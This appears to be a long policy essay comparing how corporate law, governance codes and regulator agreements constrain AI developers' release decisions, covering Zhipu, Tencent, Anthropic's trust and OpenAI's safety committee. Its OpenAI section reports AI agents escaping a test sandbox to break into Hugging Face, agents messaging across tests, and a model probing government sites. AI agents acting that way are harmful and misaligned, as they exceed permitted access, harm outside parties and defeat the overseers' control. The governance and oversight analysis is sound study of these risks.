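Chinese regulation probably explains more of Zhipu's safety disclosures than the exchange's rules do. Since December 2023, Chinese organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas have had to set up a "science and technology ethics (review) committee", and Zhipu's committee has the same name. The company also cites China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, under which many public chatbots need a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard adds detailed requirements, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a set of questions that a model should refuse to answer. The sensitive terms and refusal mechanism described in the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* closely fit that standard.

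These rules may also explain what Zhipu emphasises. The interim measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and Zhipu's instructions to the people who label its training data reflect this requirement. A list of sensitive terms is a reasonable way to catch forbidden political content, but it is less likely to catch a carefully worded question about growing a pathogen.

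A Chinese national standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is only guidance, and Zhipu may have concentrated instead on what regulators check.

Zhipu has made a voluntary promise that is closer to the release example than anything in the Hong Kong code. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release a model if they cannot keep its risk below them. The ESG report does not mention this promise where it discusses model safety. Zhipu would have found it harder to leave out if the exchange's ESG rules had a topic on AI.

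Some Chinese developers publish safety information without being listed. DeepSeek released safety evaluations of its R1 model with an article in *Nature* in 2025, when it had no public shareholders. Still, the exchange's rules required Zhipu to publish an ESG report once it had listed, and investors can compare the report's account of safety procedures with next year's. Chinese law probably determined much of the report's content.

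### Tencent's South African shareholder

Tencent is indirectly connected to the King Code through its largest shareholder, the Dutch company Prosus. Naspers, which is listed in Johannesburg, controls Prosus. Prosus held a little under a quarter of Tencent's shares in 2025, down from about 29% in 2022, before it began selling Tencent shares to buy back its own.

Tencent's shares carry one vote each, so Prosus cannot outvote all the other shareholders or give the managers orders. It can in practice block changes to Tencent's articles of association, which need three-quarters of the votes cast. Its access to the board is more useful. In 2025 Tencent's directors included Koos Bekker, who chairs Naspers, and Charles Searle, a group executive. They could ask about a new model's safety tests before its launch, but as Tencent directors they owe their duty to Tencent, whatever King V recommends to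 Naspers.

King V's disclosure form would not require Naspers to reveal whether anyone had asked, and Tencent's board discussions are confidential. Naspers's first full report under King V will cover the financial year ending in March 2027.

Tencent accounts for most of the Naspers group's value, so Naspers has a strong reason to worry about anything that could destroy Tencent. That may not be enough to make it oppose a risky release. If Tencent were the $1 trillion developer in the release example, a shareholder with just under a quarter of the company would still expect to gain about $2 billion from the release after allowing for the chance of ruin. King V's practice on fairness would let the Naspers board also consider the harm to outsiders, but it covers an organisation's own impact on society, and Naspers could argue that Tencent is responsible for the impact of its own models.

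## Anthropic: a legal duty to balance interests, and a trust that elects directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not have to report against any of the codes. But it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so a statute requires its directors to weigh the interests of people outside the company. It has also given a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of the board. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a chance to see whether the statute or the trust plays any visible part in Anthropic's decisions to slow development.

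### What the statute requires

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. The board of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document). Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

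The company's conduct affects anyone an epidemic would kill, wherever they live, so the $20 billion of expected harm in the release example belongs in the board's calculation for its own sake. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to connect their caution to the company's long-run interest, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could say openly that they were giving up $9 billion to protect strangers. A shareholder who sued them for the money would have little chance of winning.

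The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A board that counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as 50 cents would hold the model back, one that counted it as 40 cents would release it, and both would have balanced the interests. A director could also argue that a release serves Anthropic's stated benefit, because the model will speed up medical research or because humanity is safer if a careful developer stays at the frontier.

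Directors have strong legal protection when they balance these interests. A decision satisfies their duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty, so a company can shield its directors from paying damages for it, though a successful claimant could still ask for a court order.

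#### Who can sue

Directors owe no duty to members of the public based on the public's interest in the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it possible for many more people to sue. Before it, they would have needed a 2% stake, worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation from the May 2026 funding round. Now $2 million of shares is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A charity with rich supporters could afford that, although a holding like ClientEarth's 27 shares in Shell would be far too small.

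Such a charity would have some other advantages that ClientEarth lacked. Its wish to protect the public should count against it less, because the public's interests are among those the directors must balance. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect minutes and other board papers, and its Court of Chancery can hear an urgent case within weeks. But the charity would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release, which would be almost impossible if the board had debated the test results.

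#### What the company must report

At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement covers the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results and an overall assessment. The board sets the objectives and standards itself, and no outsider has to check them unless the company's certificate or bylaws require it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought rules like these gave Anthropic wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society.

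The table compares the statute with the British duty and with the King V principle on stakeholders.

| | Delaware public benefit corporation law | Section 172 | King V, Principle 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary, though Johannesburg-listed companies must report on it |
| Directors' task | Balance shareholders' interests, affected people's interests and a stated benefit | Promote the company's success for its members, having regard to others | Include stakeholders, in the organisation's long-term best interests |
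| Do outsiders count for their own sake? | Yes | No | Disputed, and probably not when interests conflict |
| Who sets their weight? | The directors | The directors | The directors |
| Test of a decision | Informed, free of conflicts and within the bounds of sound judgement | Honest belief that it serves the company | None in law |
| Report | To shareholders, at least every two years | Published yearly, for large companies | Published yearly on a standard form |
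| Who can sue? | Shareholders above a set holding | The company, or a shareholder with a court's permission | Nobody |

The Delaware duty is the firmest of the three, because a company cannot avoid it by explaining why it did not comply, and because the duty itself covers harm to outsiders. It is weaker than King V on publication. All three let the board decide how much weight to give outsiders, so it could reach either answer in the release example.

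### Who controls Anthropic

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that its legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". It created the trust to address this gap, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation.

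For the 2026 offering, Anthropic divided power among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
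| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Investors still wanted the shares. Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. It then priced 980 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At the closing, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had exercised their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total sale to about $93.5 billion.

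#### The founders

Through a single Class F share, the co-founders control almost every general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If no majority of the co-founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders in the founders' company.

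The founders' voting power far exceeds their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If Anthropic were the developer in the release example, the founders would gain about $900 million of the $9 billion with their current holdings and about $180 million after the donations. The donations would therefore weaken their financial reason to release without reducing their control.

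#### The trust

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do, however, advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions.

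In early October the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to, because one of its four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could normally break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The same rules gave the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This could matter a lot in an emergency, because trustees who learn of an action after it happens can only replace the people who approved it.

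Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not one for AI safety. That seems right given these members, though trustees can ask why a launch can't be delayed without being machine-learning researchers.

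The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later want a senior job at the company is less independent than one who could never take one, even if neither owns shares, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient toward Anthropic.

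If Anthropic had the model in the release example, the trustees could not order its executives to wait. They could persuade the directors they had elected, who could outvote the other three, or replace those directors with more cautious ones. First they would have to learn of the test results and agree on what to do, within the few weeks before launch. It is also unclear whether the decision would come to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on such a release. At OpenAI, by contrast, a safety committee has express power to halt a release.

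#### The staff vote and changes to the structure

Employees' Class E shares are the newest part of the arrangement. Anthropic planned them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), and the employees' vote can settle disputes over some of the trust's nominees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

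Staff are a sensible choice for this role partly because they know more about the models than any trustee or pension fund. But they also tend to own a lot of ordinary shares. A researcher who has seen the weapons-related model tests might back a cautious nominee, while a colleague who wants to sell shares to buy a house might prefer a director who wants to launch the model.

Stokel-Walker reports that changing the whole structure would need substantial agreement among several groups. Before the offering, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The trust's governing agreement was still private in early October, so outsiders could not check whether it offered an easier way to change the structure.

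Anthropic could also stop being a public benefit corporation, as xAI did in 2024. Since 2020, Delaware law has required only that the board propose the change and a majority of the votes support it, unless the company's certificate requires more. The founders have enough votes for a majority, but they would first need the board's approval, which the trust's four directors could refuse.

#### What the prospectus leaves open

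The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes, but it leaves Anthropic great freedom in how to respond. Mowshowitz found that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down on its own. He also describes a business plan that relies on AI models to help build their successors, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails.

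Some of this vagueness is normal, because investors may sue a company that breaks precise promises in its prospectus. The vagueness means that a shareholder who wanted to challenge a release or a delay would find little in the document to quote against the board.

### The six-week delay

A month after the prospectus appeared, Anthropic slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay mostly about legislation, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) dates the announcement to 30 November.

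In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic mainly wanted better security around the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. He adds that no incident prompted the delay.

The passage attributes the decision only to "we". It does not mention the board, the trust or the duty to balance interests, or name any group whose interests the company weighed. A reader of the announcement cannot tell whether the trustees pressed for the delay in private, the directors approved it after a long debate, or Amodei and a few colleagues made the decision alone.

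The legal form may still have helped, because directors of a public benefit corporation can accept a costly delay for the public's sake with little fear of a lawsuit. Founders with 50.1% of the votes also need not worry that shareholders will remove them for it. But both protections would have applied equally to a decision to start training in November. The stated grounds also leave the motive unclear, because better security protects the public from anyone who might steal a model and also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset.

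### Why restraint by one company achieves little

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland points out that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

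Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if the practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to impose is about two months. Unlike the pretraining delay, a wait of this kind slows the research itself.

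Competition limits the benefit further. If Anthropic leads and a rival is two weeks behind, a six-week delay postpones the first model of that generation by two weeks at most. If the rival is already ahead, as in the release example, the delay does not postpone that model at all. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

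Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting separately both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An extension of the release example shows how this works. Two developers each have the dangerous model, and a catastrophe caused by either would ruin both. If only one releases, it earns $10 billion and the other loses $5 billion of business. If both release, competition cuts their earnings to $1 billion each. Each release also adds $1 billion to each company's expected losses from a catastrophe.

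| Result for the company, $ billion | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −6 |
| Company releases | +9 | −1 |

The company does better by releasing, whether or not the rival does. The rival's managers can reason the same way, so both companies release and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited.

A board that fully counted the harm to outsiders would wait whether or not its rival released a model, because releasing its own would add $20 billion of expected harm for a gain of at most $9 billion. Delaware's statute lets a public benefit corporation choose to wait. But if the rival released its model, the careful company would lose $6 billion and the public would still face half the danger. Over several rounds, the careful company might also lose the revenue and researchers that made its restraint matter.

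This is why many people who want a slowdown want a collective one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier round of slowdowns that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A report summarised by Fudan University concluded that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, and proposed that laboratories in several countries stop together, on the same conditions and with effective verification.

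Amodei agrees that legislation is necessary but thinks one company can get others to follow, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also committed to outside evaluators before a White House accord promoted similar steps across the industry. This evidence is modest. Much of it comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion, and it mostly concerns practices that hurt a company far less than losing its lead would.

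The forecast of two to three days also omits part of the delay's purpose. If thieves would have stolen the model's weights under November's security but cannot under January's, the delay has removed a danger, even if it barely changed the date. One company's restraint can make its own models safer, but it does much less to make other companies' models safer.

### Defenders and critics

Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped select the first trustees, which he says could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

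Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News an example of what a public benefit corporation's legal form can achieve. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors could not have refused just because they thought he would be a bad owner for a public forum, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have. Such directors might not have wanted to refuse, since directors in states with constituency statutes rarely used a similar freedom to help employees when they sold their companies.

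Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is little experience to go on, because the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and do not sell anything that could cause a catastrophe.

Roberto Tallarita, whose work with Bebchuk on the Business Roundtable found few changes behind chief executives' promises, is more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, he discussed the prospectus with Frazier (2026), including what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article, he warned of "amoral drift", in which market pressure gradually pulls a company with a social mission back towards profit, and he looked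 to public regulation for firmer protection. The trust partly addresses this, since its members do not profit from the drift, but they would have to notice it, and each small step might look reasonable at the time.

Another objection is that people in the trustees' position have too much power. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. That board's stand on Israel later led seven American states to sell pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do what they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

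Fried's criticism has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors could keep making bad decisions for a long time. But if the people who stood to gain $9 billion from a release could easily remove the trustees, the trustees could not stop it. Anthropic has compromised by letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. That makes its trustees less entrenched than the Ben & Jerry's board, but also a weaker safeguard when the founders and staff all want to launch.

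### What a code would add

King V and the UK Code would each require Anthropic to explain more, though neither would give the public a vote or a claim in court. Both codes recommend an independent chair, but Anthropic's board is chaired by its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq's rules allow this arrangement without an explanation. Under either code, the company would have to give its reasons, although MiniMax's explanation for combining its top roles shows how little a board can say and still comply.

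Published explanations would be more useful for decisions like the delay. To describe it well in the annual report, the company would state who approved the delay, what security standard it had to meet before training began, and what would happen if it missed that standard in January. But a poor description can also satisfy the rules, as DeepMind's statement shows.

King V would also add independent assurance. Internal auditors could check whether the promised security improvements had happened. The Delaware statute doesn't require such a check. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, which may achieve much of this, but it does so voluntarily and could set its own terms.

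The third addition would be a record of stakeholders' interests. King V treats affected groups mainly as risks and opportunities for the organisation, but a board under Delaware's duty to balance interests would also have to consider what those groups stood to lose.

Such records could have more effect at Anthropic than at Shell. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could ask to inspect them and use them in a claim, but the trustees could act on them without going to court. If the minutes showed that the directors had barely discussed the people a model might kill, the trust could replace four of the directors.

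## OpenAI: safety powers agreed with state attorneys general

Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its board, but such a power may be hard to use against people the company depends on. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Two state attorneys general have since obtained written commitments under which a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a model's release.

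### The board's defeat in 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary's investors, the largest of which was Microsoft, could not vote for the nonprofit's directors.

On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

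The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Stokel-Walker notes that the review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so trust and safety may be harder to separate than the summary suggests.

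The episode is good evidence that formal duties have limits. No court overruled the directors, and no shareholder could outvote them. They gave way because the staff could take their knowledge to a competitor, which would have left the board in charge of very little. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Researchers at Google DeepMind who can easily leave have some power to resist a launch they consider dangerous, but at OpenAI the same freedom let staff defeat a board with a duty to humanity.

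The directors' removal of a popular chief executive is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board blocked a model. Delaying one product is a much smaller step, and fewer people would resign over it. The directors had also given their staff almost no explanation, which made it harder for anyone to take their side.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical of the restructuring, values that stake at close to $200 billion. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them.

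This was a better result for the public than OpenAI's original proposal, which, as Not For Private Gain recall, would have left an entirely separate nonprofit focused on philanthropy. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to that plan because they supervise charities in their states. They dropped their objections in return for undertakings, which are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Four of them bear directly on a dangerous release:

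- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

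The first undertaking goes further than any of the codes. In the release example, it would require the directors to ignore the $10 billion of earnings but still count the $20 billion of expected harm to others. To justify the release, they would have to believe it was worth more than $20 billion to humanity, for the kinds of reasons Anthropic's directors could also give. Directors could abuse such reasons, but would find them harder to argue than profit.

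The undertakings do not set a maximum risk. A committee that honestly judged a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe to be worth taking could allow a launch without breaching them. OpenAI has also not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. If executives treated a launch date as an ordinary commercial matter, the directors might never apply the special duty to it.

#### Who sits on the committee

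Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as its directors. In the release example, he should therefore see the weapons tests once they reach the board.

Kolter is the only committee member named in the undertakings. When OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would be independent of management, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

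According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second foundation-only director. So unless Christiano is on the committee, every member except Kolter, its chair, also serves on the board whose decisions the committee checks.

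Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. Training may not be enough when the same person has to discuss beating a rival and delaying the product in separate meetings on the same day. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who specialises in nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role". A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of corporate form, that the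 committee had formally requested two delays to models. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a body like this can change a release date, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The delays could have been a few days for paperwork or several months for a serious danger.

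#### Who can enforce the undertakings

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions at the foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter.

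A public official has practical advantages over a shareholder like ClientEarth. Nobody would question the official's motive for protecting the public, and California law exempts the state from the financial security that a private claimant normally posts to get a temporary injunction. A judge could act within days if OpenAI ignored a committee order to halt a release.

The attorney general's options are less clear if the committee agrees with the executives. Bypassing the committee would be a breach, and so would considering shareholders' returns in a safety decision, if messages or minutes proved it. A poor judgement about risk probably would not be a breach. OpenAI also has no obligation to tell the attorney general about a coming launch, which could happen between quarterly meetings.

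Members of the public can only petition. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. It exposed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the damage was far from catastrophic. But OpenAI had lost control of its models, and took about a week to realise they were responsible.

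Not For Private Gain traced the decisions before the attack. In May a team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

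All these decisions concerned testing, not release. The committee oversees processes for both development and deployment, so it could have examined how the company isolates its models. But a part-time committee is much better suited to reviewing a release, which has a planned date and a file of test results. The company would not normally ask committee members whether to restart a server after a holiday weekend. The committee could, however, have set a rule beforehand, for example that any escape from a test environment stops the tests until the committee agrees to resume them.

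They would need staff to write such a rule and check that people followed it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee must therefore rely heavily on the company's own safety teams. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

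### Pauses and review gates

In August, after the attack, OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable products, a real sacrifice in a close race.

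The September pause could have come from the committee or from Altman. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The company also had reason to be careful that month because California had announced an investigation into the July attack.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use similar documents. OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should now be required to continue any frontier training run of the kind it had paused in August. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is honest but lets the company decide when a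 weaker document is enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the arrangements after the pause. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff use it and another before release.

These measures address dangers in training and internal use that the codes hardly mention. They would also make the committee's job easier, because part-time directors can read a safety case, ask an outside expert about its weakest claim and refuse to approve it, but they cannot inspect thousands of experiments. This works only if the company sends them the safety case before training starts and treats their refusal as final.

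The table sets out what is known about the committee's part in these events.

| Decision | The committee's role |
|---|---|
| Delays to models before May 2026 | Two formal requests, according to Kolter's testimony |
| Hacking tests before the July attack | Unknown, including whether anyone told it about earlier escapes |
| Investigation after the attack | Oversight, according to OpenAI |
| September pause and restart | Unclear |
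| New safety cases and reviews | Unclear whether its approval is a condition |

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had disclosed.

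The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

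Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator complete information, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it.

Whichever account is correct, the effect on other staff matters because Kolter's committee learns about danger from people like these three and from evaluators like METR. The researchers fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, the committee will still have the power to halt a release, but it will get less warning of the dangers that would justify doing so.

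The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations were beginning such work.

### California's lawsuit

On the same day, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

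OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Neither depends on the undertakings, so Bonta could have brought similar claims against a developer with no foundation and no safety committee. The memorandum may have helped his office understand the company. It obliged OpenAI to provide timely information before the regular meetings, but Bonta now accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas. If that is true, the meetings did not give him all the information he needed.

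Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the unlawful ones. He also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each breach of the unfair-practices law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 breaches by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total up to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Courts can count more breaches, for example one for each person a company misled, but a binding order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

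Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is fast compared with the 29 months an average OECD complaint takes, but too slow to stop a launch only weeks away. His suit also concerned an attack that had already happened. To stop the launch in the release example, he would have to persuade a judge that a 1-in-1,000 danger was already a public nuisance.

### What the codes have that the undertakings lack

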